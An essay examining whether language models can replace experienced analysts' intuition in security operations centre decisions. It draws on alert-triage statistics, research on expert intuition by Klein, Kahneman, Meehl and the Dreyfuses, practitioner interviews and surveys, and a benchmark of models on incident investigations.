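# Can language models replace human intuition in complex security decisions?

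## What a security decision is, and what intuition contributes to it

A security decision is a judgement about whether an event is hostile and, if so, how to respond. Companies, hospitals and public bodies constantly make these decisions about their computer systems, and governments make them about one another in a crisis. Decision-makers seldom have all the evidence, and an adversary may be trying to mislead them. Organisations have therefore relied on experienced staff and, to an extent that is hard to determine, on their intuition. Intuition here means judging quickly from experience, without consciously comparing options.

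Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text to produce text, can now read much of what security staff read. Engineers call such a model an agent when it can also use tools, such as log searches or a command line, over several steps. Vendors already advertise agents that investigate security events from start to finish, according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on one such system. Whether a model can replace an experienced person in making a decision depends on what the decision demands and how well people make it.

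### One alert from start to finish

For computer systems, the decision usually falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports that these teams typically have two to ten people. They work from playbooks (written instructions for handling alarms) and use software that collects records from firewalls, servers and laptops in one searchable place.

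*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) reconstructs the whole sequence of a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois, from the centre's incident report and logs. On 9 November 2021 an attacker tried several machines without success. At 3:42 the next morning the attacker found a server with a badly configured database, connected to it, and two minutes later downloaded three files onto it. The attacker then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and attempt 1,069 logins.

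Detection comes first, and the decision-maker at this stage is whoever wrote the detection rules, perhaps years earlier. An alert is a notice that an event matches a suspicious pattern, and that match is the only evidence at this point. The Illinois break-in set off roughly 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them about what the server did after the attacker had control of it. No alert in the timeline marks the download itself. Analysts notice within hours if a rule is too broad, because they get more alerts than they can handle, but the rule writer learns that a rule is too narrow only if an attack surfaces some other way. Network alerts could not have revealed four of eleven successful attacks at the centre between 2018 and 2022. Rule writers therefore favour broad rules, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes the resulting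 exhaustion of analysts to the combination of rules written to miss nothing and a fixed number of people to read the output.

The next decision is triage, the choice to dismiss an alert or escalate it for deeper study. Analysts in the lowest of three tiers, who are often junior, do this work. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes the task as assessing whether the alert is valid, how severe the event is and what damage it might do. Analysts base these judgments on the alert, what they look up in the surrounding logs, and what they know about their own network.

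That last item matters because many alerts are "benign triggers", in which the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. In one case that Moosmann and colleagues took from a working SOC, the company's own scheduled vulnerability scan set off 15 alerts. It looked like an intruder probing the network from an internal computer, but anyone who checked the machine against the company's inventory could close the case at once. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed SOC staff about false alarms for *99% False Positives*, and according to Yang and colleagues, staff commonly attributed most of them to benign triggers. At the Illinois centre, 49% of alerts were benign triggers and at least another 27% were failed attacks.

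An analyst who triages an alert may never learn whether the decision was right. If the analyst escalates it, a more senior colleague finds out, and may or may not pass the answer back. If the analyst dismisses it, quite possibly nobody finds out. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. In the paper's tests, language models missed anywhere from 3% to 70% of attack alerts, depending on how the investigation was organised. In a well-known case, the retailer Target's security tools raised alerts ahead of a major data breach, and its SOC did not act on them.

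The second tier of analysts investigates. The third tier, made up of the most experienced analysts, handles major incidents and threat hunting, which means searching records for an intruder when no alert points to one. Investigators decide what the intruder did, how far the intruder got and which machines to distrust. They have far more evidence than the triage analyst had, including logs from many machines, the intruder's files and copies of whole disks. They also take far longer. The Illinois team spotted 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average, and 65% of attacks needed more than one analyst. Investigators usually learn the truth eventually, but the analyst who closed the first alert weeks earlier may not hear about it.

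Analysts also make containment decisions, choosing what to cut off and when. The Illinois analysts confirmed that a download was malicious, blocked traffic to and from the server, suspended related servers and closed outside access to the database. On 23 December, six weeks after the break-in, they restored an image of the server for forensic study and shut the machine down. Cutting off a server also stops its legitimate users, so analysts who contain too much hear complaints the same day, while those who contain too little don't find out until the intruder turns up again. Some of these choices are already automated. Since 2020, a router at the centre has handled some alerts by itself, for instance by blocking the addresses involved.

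### What it means to be right

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and 10 of them are attacks. Its triage system misses 4 of the attacks and wrongly escalates 2% of the harmless alerts, which is about 200.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 206 | 9,794 | 10,000 |

The system decides 9,796 alerts correctly, so it is about 98% accurate. A system that dismisses every alert would be 99.9% accurate, because it would get all 9,990 harmless alerts right, but it would catch no attacks.

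Accuracy is a poor measure here because the base rate, the share of all alerts that are real attacks, is only 0.1% in the example. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how the system handles harmless alerts. Other measures count missed attacks and false alarms separately. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system catches, here 6 in 10, or 60%. The false-negative rate is the share that it misses, here 40%; the two always add up to 100%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 6 in 206, or about 3%, so the analyst opens about 34 escalated cases for each real attack.

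Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the system. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *b* is 0.001, even a system with perfect recall would have a precision of only about 5% at the same *f*. A system with 60% recall would have to cut its wrong escalations from 200 a day to 6 for half of its escalations to be real.

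The example is, if anything, kind to the system. Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at the Illinois centre and could tie only 0.01% of them to successful attacks, a base rate ten times lower. At that rate the same system's precision drops to about 0.3%. Two per cent of harmless alerts would mean somewhere between 480 and 2,700 pointless escalations a day, for a team of nine. (A single attack can set off hundreds of alerts, as the database break-in did, so missing some of them need not mean missing the attack. On the other hand, triage recall counts only attacks that raised an alert to begin with.)

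Whether the 98% system is better than doing nothing depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The system catches six attacks but makes 200 needless escalations, so it is worth using if a missed attack does more than about 33 times as much harm as a wasted investigation. A serious break-in surely does. But if each escalation takes half an hour, 206 of them fill thirteen eight-hour shifts, and a team without thirteen people to spare will leave some unread, possibly including the real attacks. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) argues on these grounds that triage is really a choice of which alerts deserve scarce attention, rather than a sorting task, when the two kinds of mistake do very different amounts of harm.

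*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier work in which people also became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer among harmless ones.

### How experienced people decide

This arithmetic does not describe how experienced people make decisions. The best-known account of that comes from firefighting. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, about difficult incidents they had handled. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) identifies 156 points at which a commander could have done more than one thing. At more than 80% of them, the commander saw the situation as a familiar type and did what one does in situations of that type. The interviews showed signs of comparison between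 options at fewer than 12%, and commanders rarely felt that they were making decisions at all. Klein and his colleagues had expected more deliberation than this. They had guessed that commanders under time pressure would compare only two options, and had considered even that a radical hypothesis.

Klein calls this the recognition-primed decision model. The commander first matches the scene to a type built up from earlier fires. This gives the commander an idea of what should happen next, which cues to watch, which goals are realistic, and what action is usual. If there is any doubt about the action, the commander imagines carrying it out on this building, with this crew. If it works in imagination, the commander gives the order. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it can't be fixed, the commander drops it and tries the next most typical action in the same way. The commander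 is looking for the first option that will do, which need not be the best one, instead of listing and ranking options (Klein, 1995, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*).

One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign. The usual tool was a rescue harness, which straps on from the front, but she was lying face down. He pictured turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He also pictured strapping the harness on from behind and saw that it would strain her back. He rejected the harness and considered a rescue strap, which had the same fault. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles easily from behind, and he called for it. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the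 arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards he realised that a plain rope, which he hadn't thought of, would have been better.

The method was fast, but she was very nearly dropped. The study by Klein and colleagues is likewise good evidence that experts decide by recognition, but much weaker evidence that they decide well. Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide, and say plainly that they were not concerned with whether the decisions were correct. They also relied on commanders' memories and had no formal check on whether two coders would classify the same decision alike.

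Failing to recognize a situation can also be a warning. A fire lieutenant led his men into what looked like an ordinary house fire and sprayed water on the flames, but the water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. The researchers' explanation is that heat, sound and the effect of water normally go together, and here they didn't, so the scene didn't match any type of fire he knew.

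Klein later reviewed 25 decisions that had gone badly. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, followed by lack of timely information. The remaining cause was explaining away each clue in turn, which let decision makers keep a mistaken picture of the situation even though they had all the evidence. This finding is uncomfortable for anyone doing triage, because most of the job is explaining away suspicious clues, and the innocent explanation is nearly always true.

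### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, so he and Klein were natural opponents. They spent several years trying to work out where they differed and, to their surprise, agreed on most issues, as they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Both accept a definition by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

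If that is right, intuition can be skilled only when two conditions hold. The environment must be valid, meaning that its cues are linked to outcomes regularly enough for a person to learn them. The person must also have had the chance to learn them, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Buildings show signs before they collapse, and sick infants show subtle symptoms before the obvious ones, so experienced firefighters and nurses can have intuitions worth acting on. Kahneman and Klein put share prices and long-range political forecasts at the other extreme, where there is almost nothing to learn however long one practises.

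An environment can be valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. They consider poker and warfare valid because good moves reliably raise the odds of success, even though any one of them may fail. They also describe "wicked" environments, a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

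The physician presumably felt very sure of himself. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is no sign of being right, because a skilled intuition and a bad guess feel the same to the person who has them. People tend to feel confident when the pieces of evidence agree, even if the evidence is poor. Five log entries, for example, may agree only because they all derive from one faulty sensor. A safer test of a judgement is to ask how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

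Security work passes part of this test. A SOC analyst sees the same scheduled scans, software updates and forgetful employees every week, and this ordinary traffic is regular enough to learn. Some experimental evidence supports the value of learning it. In a simulation by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, summarised in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, general expertise helped people detect attacks, but knowledge of the particular network did more to improve the accuracy of their decisions.

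Attacks are different because the attacker chooses many of the cues and can change them once defenders have learnt them. Poker players can develop intuition even though their opponents bluff, but they play thousands of hands and soon find out who won. The Illinois centre recorded eleven successful attacks in about four years, shared among nine staff, whereas a fire commander may have been through hundreds of house fires.

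The feedback is both scarce and lopsided. An analyst who escalates a harmless alert can learn of the mistake by asking a colleague, but one who dismisses a real attack usually sees nothing happen, just as after a correct dismissal. If the attack is discovered, it is discovered late. *CORTEX* cites a 2025 IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Analysts therefore get steady practice at recognising false alarms but very little at recognising attacks, and each uneventful day seems to confirm that dismissing an alert was right. As in the typhoid ward, the feedback can reinforce bad judgement, but the problem is less severe because dismissing an alert doesn't cause an attack.

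Training can supply some of the missing practice. Kahneman and Klein count imagined and simulated fires as part of the experience that builds a fire commander's skill. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who trained on simulated alarms of which 52% were genuine later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained on alarms of which only 12% were. Real alert streams contain a far smaller share of attacks than 52%, so a SOC has to create this kind of practice itself.

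Moosmann and colleagues gave twelve full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from that SOC and asked whether each was a true or a false alarm, and why. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. This gap may reflect expertise that people can't put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that an infant had an infection before a blood test showed it, and who at first could not say how. The gap may also reflect luck, since a yes-or-no answer has a good chance of being right for the wrong reason. The study is too small to settle which. But neither expertise nor self-confidence was related to how accurate an analyst's explanations were, as one would expect if feeling sure means little.

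Recognition cannot supply an answer when a person has no experience of anything similar. One incident in Klein's fire study took place at an oil pumping station, where a huge tank had ruptured and burned behind a wall of flame fifty feet high, in bitter cold, with no water on the site. The local chiefs had long experience of fires but had never faced one like this. They floundered for two days, argued fiercely over the few things they tried, and took the third day off to plan. One of them said, "our heads were like stone." They got the fire under control after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires before and saw at once what to do.

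The firefighter who got his crew out before the floor gave way did not understand his fire either. But he knew ordinary house fires well enough to tell that this one was different, and he could safely back out without knowing why. An analyst facing a new kind of attack can sense that something is wrong only if the attack departs from a pattern she knows. If the intruder logs in with a stolen password and behaves much as its owner would, she has no mismatch to notice.

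## The view that these decisions need human intuition

Despite these limits, most people who work in SOCs seem to want a person to make the important decisions. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One, who managed a company's in-house SOC, had used a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night "ticked all the boxes for an exfiltration alert", a warning that data is being stolen. The model had no information about the company's normal routines, so it could not distinguish a backup from data theft.

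People who think these decisions need human intuition make four separate claims, and a language model's performance could disprove one without disproving the others. They argue that experienced staff know things about their own organisation that nobody has written down, notice when something they expected is missing, and cope with attacks that no record describes. They also argue that customers and employers can hold staff to account.

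### Four claims about experienced staff

The best evidence for unwritten knowledge comes from fieldwork. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than a decade of anthropological studies in company and university security operations centers. The researchers worked as analysts, partly to win their colleagues' trust, and found a great deal of knowledge that analysts used but had never put into words. Analysts consider which machines the business depends on, what kinds of people use the network and what regulators require. One practitioner interviewed said that a model without such context "does not know the corporate environment", which analysts often need to know to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

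The backup schedule, however, is written down in a configuration file, which the model didn't have. About half of the people whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed made this point. One blamed "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". So a good part of what looks like local intuition is information that a company has on record and can give to a model. The claim holds only for what nobody writes down, such as (to invent an example) that one administrator always forgets to announce maintenance work.

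*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) comes closest to the claim that intuition notices what is missing. It describes intuition as including an immediate sense that "something has started to go wrong", as when an experienced nurse sees a change in a patient's breathing or colour before the monitors register it. The fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a strangely quiet house had the same sense. In a SOC, the equivalent might be noticing that a backup didn't run or that a server's logs stopped arriving. Most detection rules fire when something happens, so an absence raises no alert unless somebody thought to write a rule for it.

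Such a rule is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, so the claim applies only to expectations that nobody has stated. There is also little evidence for the claim from security work, and none of the errors that Thurner and colleagues report is of this kind. The nurse can observe her patient directly, whereas an analyst mostly sees records that a model could read too.

One engineer said that sophisticated groups "use their own tools that no one has seen before", so a model has no data from which to identify them. An analyst expected models to handle only the repetitive work of the lowest tier. Another engineer worried that a model helping to rank alerts would favour common threats over rare and more dangerous ones.

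People lack the data as well, which weakens this claim. The fire chiefs at the burning oil tank had decades of experience, but it did not help them. Rousse and Scapini, who favour human expertise, say that intuition works in familiar situations, while new ones require slower, reflective judgement. On their account, intuition can at most warn an analyst that a case is unfamiliar, and she then has to reason it out. One security chief also doubted that new situations were so common, saying that the attacks of the past five to ten years were "still largely the same".

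The argument about accountability is different because it would hold even if models made better decisions than people. The same security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor would answer for a model's mistake, and said that customers whose files criminals had encrypted "won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability." Rousse and Scapini argue that answering for a result includes making amends and restoring trust, which only a person or an organisation can do.

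But none of this requires intuition. A manager can answer for a model's decisions much as she answers for those of a junior analyst or a purchased detection system. The person who answers for a decision also may not be the one who makes it. The manager with the backups predicted that reviewers who found the model usually right would skip more and more checks, until the model was making the decisions and nobody had noticed the change.

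### Expertise without rules

The philosophical argument for this view comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who worked in operations research. Hubert had attacked the ambitions of artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In 1980, the brothers described how people acquire skills in research for the US Air Force, and their account became an argument about which skills programs could never learn.

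A novice nurse follows a checklist that refers only to features anyone can recognise, such as a temperature above a threshold. With practice she begins to notice patterns that the list doesn't mention. Later she can choose a plan for the whole situation and use it to judge which details matter. Later still, the right plan occurs to her unprompted, although she still has to work out how to carry it out. Once she is an expert, she does that without deliberating too. When things go normally, the Dreyfuses wrote, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works."

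The expert systems of the 1980s ran on rules. Their builders asked specialists how they reached their conclusions and turned the answers into instructions for a computer. If the Dreyfuses are right, this method can't capture expertise, because the specialists no longer use the rules they recite. A program that followed those rules perfectly would perform only as well as a competent learner. A SOC playbook has the same limit, since it holds only what the team could write down for a newcomer.

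Language models do not run on written rules either. No programmer tells the model what a suspicious command looks like. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts text well, and the engineers who built it usually can't state a rule behind a given answer. Albanese and colleagues accept the Dreyfuses' premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that because nobody can reduce an analyst's skill to fixed rules, a system that learns from data may be able to acquire that skill when older software could not.

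Hubert Dreyfus died in 2017, before language models came into wide use, so he never had to account for them, as Martin and Williams point out in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid revisit his critique in light of learning systems and grant that recent progress has exceeded even optimistic forecasts. Rousse and Scapini defend the Dreyfus account of skill but concede that novices can now produce expert-level work with AI. They hold that only people can direct that work, judge it and answer for it.

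Psychologists also dispute the Dreyfus model's account of human skill. Fernand Gobet, who studies expertise, argues that experts recognise situations quickly because they have stored large numbers of patterns, and that they also search ahead deliberately, as chess players do. Rousse and Scapini reply that the model allows experts to step back and deliberate, at least when they want to go on learning. Gobet's position is harder for defenders of human intuition to accept, because if an expert's intuition consists of stored patterns, a machine could in principle store them too. Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition has the same implication.

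The remaining argument is about experience. A language model has learnt from a vast amount of general text, but it has never worked in the SOC of the company installing it. An analyst with five years there has telephoned the people behind the alerts and seen how some of her decisions turned out. This argument is weaker than the Dreyfuses' original, because a model could later gain such experience, but it is harder to dismiss because it applies to any newly installed model.

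Albanese and colleagues propose to give the model the experience it lacks through an apprenticeship. The model works on real cases beside an analyst, who corrects it and explains why. A researcher observes and notes what the corrections reveal, and the notes and conversations are then used for further training. The proposal is still mainly a design, with a preliminary case study at one SOC. If it works, the argument from experience will fail only in the organisations that train a model this way.

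Defenders of human intuition can also argue that novices need experts to learn from. Rousse and Scapini warn that AI may remove the entry-level jobs in which people develop the judgement needed to supervise it. In a SOC, those jobs are mostly triage. One analyst in the interviews feared the same loss of skill and asked how many people could still read a paper map.

### What practitioners hand over and what they keep

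Thurner and colleagues interviewed people from 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants included analysts, engineers, managers and "red teamers", who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. All had used language models. Each listed possible uses for the models, rated them for impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it.

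The participants liked using models for work with text. Almost all found them helpful for summarising reports on current threats, and several SOCs were using or testing them to write incident reports, which analysts find tedious. A red teamer who had logs from an unfamiliar wireless controller gave a model the manual and then the logs, and got a usable interpretation. The participants were much more reluctant to use models for detection and incident analysis. One said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." Most would accept help with triage, but clearly preferred assistance to automation.

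Besides the backups, they described several errors from their own use. A model writing detection rules mixed up different products. General-purpose models often wrote faulty log searches. A triage trial produced answers too generic for the customers' systems, and phishing filters treated broken English as a sign of malice. Most of these errors look like gaps in local or specialist knowledge, which is consistent with the argument from experience.

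Not everyone agreed. One analyst thought a slow response was a greater risk than a wrong one, saying, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal". The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. In both cases, a mistake does little harm and somebody can undo it the next day.

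The refusals are weaker evidence than the reported errors, because many refusals rested on expectation. Thurner and colleagues marked which statements came from use and which from imagination. The objection to models raising alarms came from imagination, as did the belief that models can't unpick deliberately disguised malicious code, which participants called an "unsolvable problem". One engineer who used models every day admitted to not fully understanding them. The interviews also took place over fifteen months, so some opinions are about models that have since been replaced.

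How analysts use language models may be a better guide than their opinions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. In 31% of the queries, the analyst wanted to understand, analyse or write a command, and typically pasted in a line and asked what it did. Another 22% were about wording, such as making an incident description clearer, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and those came from just seven analysts.

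Singh and colleagues infer that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. They may be right, but the set-up offers a simpler explanation. The model had no access to the internet or the company's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it would have had little context for a verdict on an alert. Its explanations also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who only asked what a command did might still get something close to a verdict.

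The queries show a division of labour. The analysts, more than half of whom were in the lowest tier, supplied the knowledge of the case and went to the model for general technical knowledge they lacked. The study has no data on the accuracy of either the analysts or the model, so it is unknown whether the analysts' verdicts were right.

The broadest evidence is a survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff. It covers AI in general, not only language models. According to Bromiley's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026), 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. They complained of false alarms, trouble recognising new threats and confident answers that were wrong. About two-thirds said AI guidance had sent them in the wrong direction at least once in the past year.

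Respondents also marked the tasks in which they had confidence in AI decisions without human involvement.

| Task | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Ranking vulnerabilities by urgency | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Judging unusual behaviour | 29% |

In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley, who also works for a security company, explains the order by saying the tools are good at structured problems and weak at "novel, context-dependent calls". This fits the claims about local knowledge and unfamiliar attacks. He also describes practitioners as comfortable with AI classifying threats, which overstates the result, since fewer than half chose even that option.

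The rise from 45% to 63% does not mean that the tools got worse, because the share of practitioners using AI in their security work went from 50% to 78% over the same year, which gave more people the chance to see it fail. Bromiley gives no matching figure for how often a colleague or a playbook had misled practitioners. Only 25% track recall, so most respondents can't know how many real attacks their AI misses. Even as practitioners report more failures, they are moving AI closer to the decision, and incident investigation has become its most common use, at 47%, ahead of anomaly detection.

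### Which claims a test could settle

None of these studies compares the accuracy of people and models on the same cases. Practitioners' reports are useful because they describe failures that a laboratory might miss. But practitioners can't easily judge their own accuracy, because they seldom get the prompt feedback on missed attacks that Kahneman and Klein would require. An analyst may remember every mistake the model made about the backups without ever learning that some of the alerts she dismissed were real attacks.

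A fair test of local knowledge would be to give the same alerts to a company's SOC analysts and to equally skilled outsiders who have the company's inventory and schedules. If the outsiders still do worse, the difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the insiders' unwritten knowledge helps. A model with the same records could take the same test.

The claim about missing things is just as testable, though it seems to have attracted less attention. An experimenter could delete an expected event from some cases, leave others intact, and count correct detections and false alarms. Researchers usually test how a system handles unfamiliar attacks by leaving one type of attack out of the data used to train or tune it, then testing it on that type. This is harder with language models, because their training text is so large that it may include attacks that are new to the experimenter. The attack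 must also be new to the human analysts.

Thurner and colleagues suggest an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. This would show how the model changes analysts' decisions. To test whether it could replace them, the experiment would also need cases that the model decides alone.

Who should be accountable to a customer after a break-in is a question for contracts, law and management, and it would remain open even if the model had a better record than people. Researchers could measure whether people examine a case more carefully when they are accountable for it, and whether that makes them more accurate.

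## The view that models can take over the judgement

A person can believe that experienced analysts have real intuition and still think a model could replace them. The argument starts from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. If he is right, an analyst's feel for an alert comes from the cases she has seen, and a system trained on more cases might judge alerts better.

### Intuition as a store of cases

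Simon's evidence came largely from chess. For *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put back most of the pieces and a beginner only a few. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did little better than the beginner. Masters remember real positions well because they have seen so many games that they recognise whole clusters of pieces, not because they have better memories in general. Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns.

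A model could in principle build up a larger store than any analyst, by learning from break-ins at thousands of organisations. The trouble is getting the cases, because a SOC seldom learns whether it was right to dismiss an alert. A model trained on a SOC's closed cases would learn what the analysts decided, including any attacks they waved through. Language models have also learnt mostly from text about attacks, such as manuals and incident reports, which is more like reading about chess than playing it. (Newer models do practise, on tasks where a computer can check the answer.)

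A machine may not need to decide the way an expert does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. An agent that can read every relevant log for every alert may have less need for the hunches analysts use to choose which log to open.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with mechanical rules long before language models existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of forecasts such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would break parole. Each study compared forecasts that professionals made in their heads with those from a simple formula, which applied fixed weights to information about the same people. The formula did at least as well in nearly every study.

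*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared formulas with professional judgement across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the professionals in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) put the advantage at about 13% in mental health. So a formula usually does as well as the expert or slightly better, and it costs much less.

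Formulas outperform people mainly because they are consistent. A formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, while a person's answer shifts with mood, tiredness and the previous case. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses of 29 clinical psychologists, one for each psychologist, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the people they imitated. This partly answers the worry about training a model on analysts' own verdicts. The model could average out their random errors, although it would still learn any mistake they all make.

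Meehl also described a case where a formula would fail. It predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he always does, but he has just broken his leg. Someone who knows this should overrule the formula, because it has no variable for broken legs. A language model seems better placed than a formula to handle such exceptions, since it can read a note about the leg or, in security work, a ticket announcing tonight's maintenance.

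But a language model may lack the consistency that made formulas outperform experts. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, had two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeat a set of security investigations three times, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The scores were fairly stable overall, but GPT-4o's varied more on the harder cases. The models didn't always use the same commands on similar questions, and one wrong command could change the outcome. Meehl's findings are good evidence that expert judgement can be beaten, but weaker evidence that a language model, rather than a plain scoring rule, is the way to beat it.

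### How often analysts go wrong

Models that might replace analysts should be judged against how well analysts actually perform. Moosmann and colleagues tested working analysts, who got about one verdict in six wrong. The study did not directly measure how often analysts disagreed, but if the errors were spread evenly across the six cases, two analysts picked at random would have given opposite verdicts about 30% of the time.

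Research outside security suggests that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fatigue makes this worse. In Norman Mackworth's wartime research for the Royal Air Force, people watched a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and within half an hour they were detecting 10% to 15% fewer. An analyst's work is more varied, so her attention may last longer.

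The evidence from alerts themselves is less clear. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, two groups of people judged simulated alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group worked 40% more slowly and its precision was 47% lower. The higher share of false alarms could lower precision this much without any decline in judgement. Someone who catches 80% of attacks and wrongly escalates 20% of false alarms would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of attacks they caught.

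Attacks are far rarer in a real alert stream than in either experiment. Analysts probably miss more of them under those conditions, but few SOCs measure this. A model that handles each alert as a separate task should not become less accurate through boredom or because the last five hundred alerts were harmless. If the model can do the job at all, this is probably its clearest advantage over a person.

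### Models on a junior analyst's work

Jajodia and colleagues built a test called SIABench to find out whether models can take over the judgement, and pitched it at the level of a junior analyst. They took 25 incidents from websites that train security staff. Each incident comes with evidence, such as captured network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory or a phishing email, and several questions, 229 in all. The researchers rewrote questions that gave too much away. For example, they asked whether there was any evidence that the network had been scanned for openings and, if so, where the scan came from, instead of asking which address had scanned it.

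An agent worked on one question at a time. It planned a step, ran a tool, read a summary of the output and planned again, until it had an answer, gave up or ran out of turns. The researchers tested 11 models this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, fully solving 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 solved 5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, solved 4. The three Llama models, which anyone can download, solved none.

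That is a low score, but the measure is strict, because one wrong answer out of about nine means the model fails the whole incident. Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions in an average incident correctly, and GPT-5 81%. A model that got each question right 82% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about four incidents, so eight is better than it sounds. But an investigator who gets even one thing wrong may leave the intruder a way back in.

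The two best models, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, rarely gave up. GPT-5 failed on 19% of questions, mostly by giving a confident wrong answer (15% of all questions). Many failures followed from an earlier one. For instance, a model that couldn't extract a malicious file from the network traffic then got everything about that file wrong. On the hardest memory analysis, Sonnet 4.5 answered only a third of the questions and GPT-5 about a quarter.

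Solutions to all 25 incidents are on the internet, so the models might have remembered some answers. To make this less likely, the researchers reworded the descriptions and renamed the files. They also gave GPT-5 four challenges published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. A bigger limitation is that SIABench ranks models against one another and includes no scores for people, so it can't show whether a junior analyst would have solved more or fewer than eight incidents.

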